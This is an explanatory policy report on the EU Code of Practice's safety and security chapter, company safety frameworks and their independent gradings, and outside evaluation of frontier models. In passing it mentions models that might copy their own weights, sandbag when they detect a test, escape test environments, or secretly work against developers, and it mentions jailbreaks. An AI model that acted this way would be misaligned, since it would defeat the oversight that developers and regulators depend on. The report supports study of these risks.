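OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical threats, and says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The Code's examples of suitable methods include one for this difficulty, "proxy evaluations for classified materials", meaning tests on stand-in tasks.

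### Deciding what is acceptable

Commitment 4 requires the company to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. For each of the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable systemic risk tiers, which are levels based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

OpenAI defines three tiers of cyberattack capability for its models. A Tier 1 model gives help comparable to public resources or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. At Tier 3, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. If a model reached Tier 3, OpenAI would have to define a fourth tier to keep following the Code.

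These descriptions are clear enough to discuss but hard to check from outside. OpenAI compares test scores with preset levels, but its public framework does not give those levels. It then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, which is reasonable when tests are imperfect but means that an outsider cannot tell which score would move a model from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

The public framework contains no tiers for manipulation. The Code lets a company use other criteria when tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four mandatory risks. On the public text alone, OpenAI therefore falls short of Measure 4.1. However, OpenAI refers to "this risk tier" under the manipulation heading, so the unpublished Framework may contain one.

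The public version also omits two other required parts of a Framework: a forecast of when the company expects its models to exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, and a description of the safeguards that each tier would require. The Code does not oblige OpenAI to publish either. Companies that need a starting point can use the public-domain example framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, which includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers.

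The company compares its results with its criteria and adds a safety margin for errors, such as tests that missed an ability or safeguards that users might get around. For example, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

Measure 4.2 of the Code allows a provider to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. Its wording is weaker on unreleased models, because its framework covers internal use only "in some cases", while the Code covers a model's whole life, including development.

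### Safeguards and the Security Goal

Commitment 5 covers safeguards against harmful use or behaviour. A company can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to vetted users at first. The safeguards must withstand attempts to break them, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI lists automated detection, human review and investigations among its methods, but does not say which safeguards belong to which tier.

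Commitment 6 is about the theft of a model's weights, also called its parameters. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the company can neither monitor that use nor cut it off.

The company therefore sets a Security Goal, which states the attackers its security must withstand. These must include at least insiders and capable groups that do not work for a government. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group starts with substantial tools for cyberattacks but no access to the company. Insiders include AI models, since a model might try to copy its own weights elsewhere.

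The Code requires the company to consider "other expected threat actors" in light of its models' current and expected capabilities. It does not explicitly name foreign intelligence services, but a company with one of the most capable models in the world would struggle to argue that it does not expect governments to be interested in its models.

To meet the goal, the company keeps a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypts the weights, limits who can access them and reviews that access at least every six months. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

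OpenAI describes encryption, access controls, approval by several people, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a running model can reach. It also cites outside audits and security certifications. But the public framework does not name the attackers these measures should stop, so a reader cannot judge whether the measures are enough.

### What goes into the Model Report

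The Model Report brings these results together for the AI Office. Besides the company's reasons for accepting the risks, Commitment 7 requires:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it should behave, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message)
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
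- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
- the Security Goal and the measures for meeting it
- reports from outside evaluators, where available
- plans for developing the model over the next six months
- any discovery that changes the wider risk, such as a much cheaper way to train capable models

The random samples make it harder for a company to show only favourable examples, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

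A company must update the report when it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. OpenAI promises only to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and one of its exceptions is broader than the Code's. The Code exempts a company if the model's capabilities, propensities (the ways it tends to behave) and affordances (which include the tools it can use) have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that the capabilities have not *materially* changed.

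If OpenAI connected an unchanged model to a payment service, the new tool would change the model's affordances, so this exception in the Code would not apply. Under OpenAI's own wording, however, the company could decide that the model's capabilities were the same and skip the six-month update. A separate promise to update the report when a new integration materially increases risk might still require one, but only if OpenAI concluded that the risk had increased.

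### A timeline for one release

The following dates are for an invented company that has signed the chapter and plans to release its first model with systemic risk on 1 June 2027. Every weekday counts as a business day, even if it is a public holiday.

| Date | What the company does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Learns that its planned training run will pass 10^25 operations | The two-week notification period starts |
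| 25 January | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks at most |
| 22 February | Confirms its Framework through its own approval process | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 1 March | Gives the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Within five business days of confirmation |
| February to April | Runs lighter tests during training | At trigger points set in the Framework |
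| April and May | Carries out the full risk assessment | Before release; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests |
| 1 June | Releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |
| 10 September | Confirms an updated Model Report for a version with new tools | Before the new version is available |
| 15 September | Releases the new version | After the new assessment and report are complete |
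| 17 September | Gives the AI Office the updated report | Within five business days of confirmation |
| 17 March 2028 | Sends the next update, unless an exception applies | At least every six months |
| 1 June 2028 | Assesses whether the Framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to |
| 1 June 2037 | Can discard its detailed documentation on the model | At least ten years after release |

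The Framework is due four weeks after the company notifies the Commission, long before the model is finished. If the company releases the model less than six weeks after the notification, the Framework is due earlier, two weeks before release. A company that already has models on the market, such as OpenAI, would normally update its existing Framework.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Model Report as due before release, but the Code allows some delay. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, in this case on 22 June. The company must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any changes to the wider risk. The AI Office may therefore receive the full test results three weeks after the public gets the model.

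Even without the delay, the company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. It can send the report on the morning of 1 June and release the model the same day.

### Simplified routes

A company can save work on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The Code calls the older model a safe reference model and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no more than very slightly higher on relevant benchmarks (standard tests), and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the company developed that model itself.

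The company does not need outside evaluators for such a model. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-month updates. It still needs a Framework and a Model Report that justifies the comparison. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model is the obvious candidate for these exemptions.

The rule is weak on older models. Any model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

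Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps can write a less detailed Model Report, as far as their size and capacity make this necessary. They can also ask the AI Office for help arranging outside testing. But they get no extra time, so the invented company would face the same deadlines whether it had 80 employees or 8,000. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers, large or small, would have these duties.

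### What outsiders can check

Commitment 10 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. Much of the evidence therefore goes only to the AI Office. The middle column below shows what the Code entitles the Office to see. OpenAI does not say in its post or its public framework when it gave the Office these documents.

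| Part of the Code | What OpenAI has made public | What only the AI Office can see | What OpenAI asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (Measures 1.1–1.4) | A summary and the process for updates | The full Framework, with forecasts for higher tiers | That the framework is and will remain state of the art |
| Identification (2.1–2.2) | Four risks and their definitions | The scenarios, and how OpenAI treated other risks | That it uses structured processes |
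| Analysis (3.1–3.5) | An outline of its methods; some results in system cards | All relevant results, with random samples | That its tests are state of the art |
| Acceptance (4.1–4.2) | Tiers for three of the four risks | The safety margins and reasons for each model | That it does not deploy models with unacceptable risk |
| Safeguards (5.1) | Types of monitoring and review | Every safeguard on each model, and its limits | That the safeguards are appropriate |
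| Security (6.1–6.2) | General controls and certifications | The Security Goal and all measures | That the controls protect the weights |
| Model Report (7.1–7.7) | System cards and its rules for updates | The report itself | That it will update the report when necessary |
| Records (10.1–10.2) | The published summaries | Detailed architecture and key decisions, on request | That the summaries reflect its practice |

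When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card about the model's testing and safety. System cards can make a company's account more credible, but the company chooses what goes into them. The AI Office can compare a system card with the Model Report and notice if an unfavourable result is missing.

### When a company rewrites its framework

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that commitment.

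Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also promised regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

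In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. They note that the company did not lower any existing safeguard, but they worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

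A Commission spokesman confirmed in April that Anthropic has signed the Code (Reuters, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, 2026). But the Code's rules on updates apply to a signatory's Safety and Security Framework, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not be that document. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It covers all four of the Code's mandatory risks, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy has no category for manipulation. If the compliance framework is Anthropic's Framework under the Code, rewriting the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy did not in itself trigger any duty to the AI Office.

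The separation works only if the two documents lead to the same decisions. If the compliance framework rules out a release but managers go ahead because the voluntary policy lets them take competitors into account, the company would have broken its Framework. Measure 1.3 requires an early assessment of the Framework when there are reasonable grounds to believe that such a breach has happened or will happen.

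If a signatory made Anthropic's change in its actual Framework, it would have to record in a changelog how and why the Framework changed, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. For a version confirmed on 24 February 2026, the deadline would have been 3 March. OpenAI promises to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, but the five-day deadline still applies to what it sends the Office. The signatory would also have to update its Model Report if its reasons for accepting the risks depended on the old promise.

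The Code does not forbid a signatory to weaken its Framework, and the signatory would not need the AI Office's consent to do so. The weakened Framework must still be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that providers accept. This gives some protection against the race to the bottom that Williams and Freund fear, because a company could not defend a weaker rule just by showing that its competitors had adopted the same one.

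Measure 4.2 would also remain in force, and it contains a version of the pledge that Anthropic dropped. A signatory can proceed only if the risks from its model are acceptable, even if its competitors are less careful. It could try to avoid this constraint by rewriting its criteria to accept more risk whenever similar models are already available. But it would then have to justify to the AI Office how those criteria keep the risk acceptable, and pointing to what competitors do would not show that.

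It is less clear whether the Code requires security against governments. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic now includes protection against weight theft by state-level attackers only in its recommendations for the industry. The Code's minimum does not name such attackers, so a signatory could make the same change in its Framework without obviously breaching the Code. To show a breach, the AI Office would have to argue that a leading developer should expect attacks from governments.

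Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, between 2 April and 26 May 2026, each with a marked-up comparison. If a signatory changed its Framework that often, the AI Office would receive four versions in about three months and would have to check whether several small changes added up to a large one.

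## An independent grading of companies' safety frameworks

At least a dozen companies, including OpenAI, have published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded twelve of these frameworks against the same criteria. The scores show how developed the large companies' written plans were about eight months before enforcement began. Several of the companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

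### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. SaferAI graded the twelve that had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others had made the promise but had published nothing, including the French developer Mistral.

The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them and decides what is acceptable, which safeguards it applies, and how it governs the whole process. SaferAI had released earlier ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

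A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention, 25 percent for limited information, 50 percent for a decent account with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm promises ("will") scored higher than vague ones ("may consider").

One researcher scored governance and another scored everything else. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. Within each of the four areas, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important, and the overall score is the simple average of the four areas. Anthropic, for example, scored 26 percent for identifying risks, 21 for analysis, 41 for safeguards and 49 for governance, or 34 percent overall.

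### The scores

That was the highest total, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent, the Emirati technology company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18.

These scores are very low, but SaferAI deliberately set a standard that no AI company was close to meeting. Its criteria resemble parts of the Code but do not match them measure by measure, so a score of 34 percent does not mean that a company complies with a third of the Code.

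Four of the governance criteria come close to the roles and the risk culture that Commitment 8 describes.

| Criterion | Closest part of Commitment 8 | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Support and monitoring | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; eight companies 0% |
| Internal audit | Assurance | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; seven companies 0% |
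| Board risk committee | Oversight | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine companies 10% or less |
| Risk culture | Measure 8.3 | NVIDIA, 75% | Anthropic and xAI 50%; eight companies 10% or less |

The two leaders had different gaps. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can reverse management decisions, but the company's framework described neither a risk officer nor an internal audit of AI risk. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy and approves decisions on training and release. SaferAI could not tell whether this officer makes the risky decisions or independently checks them, two roles that Measure 8.1 keeps apart.

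Amazon and Meta are large listed companies with internal auditors, but both scored 0 percent for internal audit because their AI frameworks included no role for those auditors.

Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent on that criterion. Most frameworks therefore explained who makes the decision and on what basis, but few assigned anyone uninvolved in the decision to check it.

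### What a company could reach by copying its competitors

SaferAI also calculated what a framework would score overall if it matched the highest score any company achieved on each of the 65 criteria, using the same weights. The researchers call this the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median company | Best existing text combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
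| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

On governance, this imaginary company would have Anthropic's risk officer, OpenAI's board committee, Microsoft's internal audit, and the management risk committee and yearly outside audit that G42 promises. It would also run regular safety drills, as NVIDIA says it does. Each of these arrangements is already in some company's framework, so it is hard to argue that an AI company could not adopt them.

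The highest score a company could reach by copying others is much lower for risk analysis, because no company has written good text on it. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of damage above $500 million. SaferAI suggests that companies have failed to adopt known governance practices, whereas the practices needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. This seems right, because a company can appoint a risk officer within months, but better risk analysis may require methods that nobody has developed.

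There are two reasons to discount the 75 percent ceiling a little. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies that SaferAI counts as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company with less dangerous models can promise a great deal because it may never have to keep those promises. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, as it discloses in a footnote. G42 came second on governance, and the ceiling would be lower without its two scores of 90 percent, for the risk committee and the outside audit.

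### What changed in 2026

SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. A later revision of the paper mentions version 3, which dropped the pledge to pause, but does not score it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers newer documents. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and published their average grades in July. The experts graded six subjects, including safety frameworks, for which the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence but not its grades.

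| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance | Institute's grade for frameworks | Latest framework the institute listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026), with the Frontier Compliance Framework |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
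| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | None published |

Anthropic scored 34 percent and later received a B-, but this does not mean it improved, because the graders, the scale and the documents all differ. The text of the new frameworks is better evidence of change, and that evidence is mixed on governance.

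Meta has moved closest to the kind of arrangement the Code describes. SaferAI gave it 0 percent for a risk officer, but Meta's April 2026 framework makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for risk assessments and requires the Chief AI Officer to give the director enough staff, money and computing power. However, the director works under the Chief AI Officer, who also approves releases. Future of Life Institute staff found no internal or external audit in the framework.

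Google DeepMind's new framework states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". This wording is close to Measure 8.1, but the framework does not identify the person or body that decides, or describe an executive risk officer or audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that version 3.0 replaced the three internal councils named in version 2.0 with an "appropriate governance function".

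Anthropic's policy now lets the company justify a decision partly by comparing its risks with those of its competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must explicitly approve the decision. Anthropic also promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. The institute counts this promise as an improvement, but SaferAI had already found it in version 2.2 of the policy.

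Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance frameworks now use the same figures for systemic risk as SB 53, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. These figures set how severe an event must be to count, but not how probable a company may allow it to become, so they do not fill the gap that SaferAI identified.

The reviewers' harshest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The European Commission's enforcement powers began less than four weeks after that article.

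The institute also gives each company an overall grade. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies. Between the two editions, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. These grades are a weak measure of readiness for the AI Office, because they also cover matters such as military work and performance on safety benchmarks. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, an endorsement the AI Act does not require.

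Both gradings went out of date quickly. The institute used version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although version 3.3 was out by 26 May. Its framework sheets also omit OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which appeared six days before the evidence cutoff. According to the institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the December scores are no longer its latest.

### What companies have said

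Companies could add to the public evidence by answering the institute's 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time since the index began that xAI had not answered.

OpenAI disclosed in the survey that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" of a model, an admission that a company would be unlikely to put in a framework. No other company explained how its outside tests related to its internal use, so OpenAI's candour exposed it to a criticism that its competitors avoided.

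The main defence of loosely worded frameworks is that rigid promises put careful companies at a disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, notes that a company with fixed thresholds could lose ground to competitors that go ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy. SaferAI accepts that flexibility can be useful while companies are still learning which practices work, but it objects that an outsider cannot hold a company to a promise that depends on the company's own later judgment or on what its competitors do.

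That objection is especially strong under the AI Act, because a framework may be a good working document for engineers but still leave a supervisor with very little to enforce.

### Published policy and actual practice

Both gradings depend on what companies choose to publish, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its published framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI's method gives credit for the promise and deducts nothing for breaking it. A company with an excellent testing team and a short, cautious framework would miss out on marks for work it does but does not describe.

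The institute tried to look at companies' conduct as well as their policies. On whistleblowing, its reviewers thought the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but marked the company down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that restricts criticism of the company. A grader who read only the policy would have missed this. Even so, the institute usually has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, because it cannot inspect their records.

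The graders also cannot see what signatories give the AI Office in confidence. Mistral received an F because it had no public framework, but the AI Office may hold a confidential one. SaferAI graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive than the company's Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic uses the Frontier Compliance Framework for the Code, the study's best-known score does not apply to the document relevant to the Code.

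Some individual scores are also debatable. xAI received 50 percent for risk culture partly because it might survey its employees about future developments in AI, and Anthropic received the same score for compulsory training in information security. Another grader could reasonably have given either company a much lower score. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind its scores, so readers can find such cases. The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, which hides how much they disagreed.

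The ranking at the top depends on the weights. If governance did not count, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33 percent to 29 percent. The one-point gaps in the published total between these two companies, and between Meta and Google DeepMind, are too small to be meaningful. The wide gap between the two leaders and most of the others is more likely to remain under a different method.

A perfect score would show only that a framework contains the right parts. A company could still set a clear threshold for dangerous capabilities so high that a dangerous model never reaches it, or hire an outside auditor who does not understand the tests. SaferAI acknowledges that its method cannot detect either problem.

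SB 53 may make the scores harder to interpret over time. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer of its own published framework, which encourages developers to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them. If a company's score falls next year, its safety work may have deteriorated, or its lawyers may have weakened its commitments by replacing "will" with "may". SaferAI found that kind of edit in xAI's framework between February and August 2025, and xAI did not explain it.

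An outside auditor with access to company records could settle some of these questions. Anthropic's yearly review is a start, but it does not cover whether the company's procedures reduce the risk. The AI Office can go further by asking for the evidence behind a particular statement in a framework. If a company promises regular safety drills, the Office can request the dates, the reports and a list of what the company changed afterwards. A company that holds the drills should be able to provide these within days.

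## Outside testing: hired evaluators and the AI Office itself

Records can show whether a company held a safety drill, but someone has to test a model to find out what it can do. The company's own testers work for an employer that wants to release the model, so EU rules also provide for outside testers. A provider that has signed the Code's safety and security chapter must normally appoint independent external evaluators. The Commission can also test a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, whether or not the provider has signed the Code.

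### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, makes outside testing part of the full risk assessment a company carries out before release. The evaluators must be qualified for the systemic risk they test, so a company that hires a cyberattack specialist may need someone else to test for biological weapons risks.

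Besides the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, the Code lets a company go ahead without an outside evaluator if it started looking early and could not appoint anybody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. If the company's own tests put the model just below its limit for acceptable risk, it may need to add safeguards before release.

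An evaluator must know the risk in question, have experience of testing models, keep its own systems secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. It must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company must not control its conclusions. In return, the company must give it adequate means to do the work:

- Access: where appropriate, this includes the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards.
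- Information: the evaluator may need the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results.
- Time: at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.
- Resources: these include computing power and engineers who can fix faults that make the model look weaker than it is.

The company must not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs or the model's answers without permission. Otherwise it could learn what the tests contain and train the model to pass them.

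Outside testing continues after release. Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The company publishes its criteria for choosing among applicants. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for tests before release, so evaluators who want one could put it in their contract.

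The AI Office learns about this work through the Model Report. The company must explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision to proceed, and describe the access they received. Alternatively, it can have the evaluators send their own account of their access and resources directly to the Office. That would be more convincing, because evaluators have less reason than the company to call limited time or access adequate.

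### When the company pays and chooses the tester

An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer takes a risk when it writes a harsh report, because the developer can hire somebody else next time. Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the developer for access to the newest models, which it needs for its research. Selection can also bias the results without any pressure on the evaluator, since a company choosing among three qualified firms may prefer the one whose tests its models usually pass. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as a lopsided power dynamic, with no uniform set of rules to correct it.

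The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. On 12 June 2026, it opened applications for a workshop. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the Office sought applicants with either experience in testing models for systemic risk or a strong record in AI governance. It selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the online workshop on 15 July.

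The AI Office published its workshop report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the proposal that evaluators should have expertise in the risk and skill in testing, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The proposal received positive feedback, but participants raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying how the scoring would work and what would count as financial and management independence. The Commission describes the report as the AI Office's current view, which may change as the field develops.

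Financial independence is hard to score because nearly every private evaluator needs money or access from developers. A ban on payments would leave few evaluators able to work. A limit on the share of income from any one developer would favour large consultancies over the small nonprofits that do much of the specialist testing, though it seems more reasonable than a ban. A consultancy with thousands of clients could easily meet the limit and still want to protect a profitable partnership with the developer.

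### When the Commission can test a model itself

In an Article 92 evaluation, the company does not choose the tester. The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, lists two grounds on which the AI Office may conduct an evaluation. The Office must consult the AI Board first in either case.

- Compliance: the Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider meets its duties, if the information it has gathered through formal requests is insufficient.
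- Systemic risk: the Office can evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

Under Article 90, the panel can send such an alert when it suspects a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The words "in particular" mean the Office does not have to wait for an alert. It also does not have to act on every alert, since under Article 92 it "may" conduct evaluations.

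Before it asks for access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code shows how a company builds and runs its model, but most of what the model has learned is in its weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore specifies that access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Access can extend to every level that the provider's employees have. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings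 Implementing Act*.

Deep access matters because a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, gives the example of METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. METR warned that its test setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that the organization lacked information important for interpreting the results. The Commission could have demanded that information if it was appropriate to the evaluation's purpose.

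The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the Commission's testing, to guard against the provider watching the tests and adjusting its model.

### The Commission's experts and test environments

The Commission can run evaluations with its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can take the experts directly from the Scientific Panel, select them after an open call, choose them from a standing list, or hire them through public procurement. Under the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, members should receive adequate pay for tasks the AI Office requests, so the company under evaluation does not pay them.

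When it checks an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. A stricter rule could exclude many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models, because they have usually gained it under agreements with the companies that make them.

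In his comments on the draft, Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, called these criteria too narrow because they did not explicitly cover research funding, free computing time or seats on advisory boards. He pointed out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the previous three years. But he accepted that AI is a small field, and proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028. He wanted experts to declare their interests and to wait 12 months before taking a job with a provider. The final regulation requires the declaration, but its article on independent experts contains no waiting period.

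A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

In September 2026, the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely on providers' claims about the most advanced models. The German trade site etailment, citing Heise, reported that the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. When asked, the Commission gave no details, including on specific model versions. It will have to protect any model weights it holds from theft and prevent the models from escaping, as several did from companies' own test environments earlier in the year.

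### The promise of embedded evaluators

Those escapes also made companies more willing to accept outside evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a period and can follow a model's development, instead of testing a finished version from outside. At the White House on 29 September, both companies also signed a voluntary accord that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

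Anthropic promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training and speak with staff. It chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

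Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival. But the Code also requires independent evaluators to have suitable policies on conflicts of interest, and Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is an obvious conflict to address. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI offers access only to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use.

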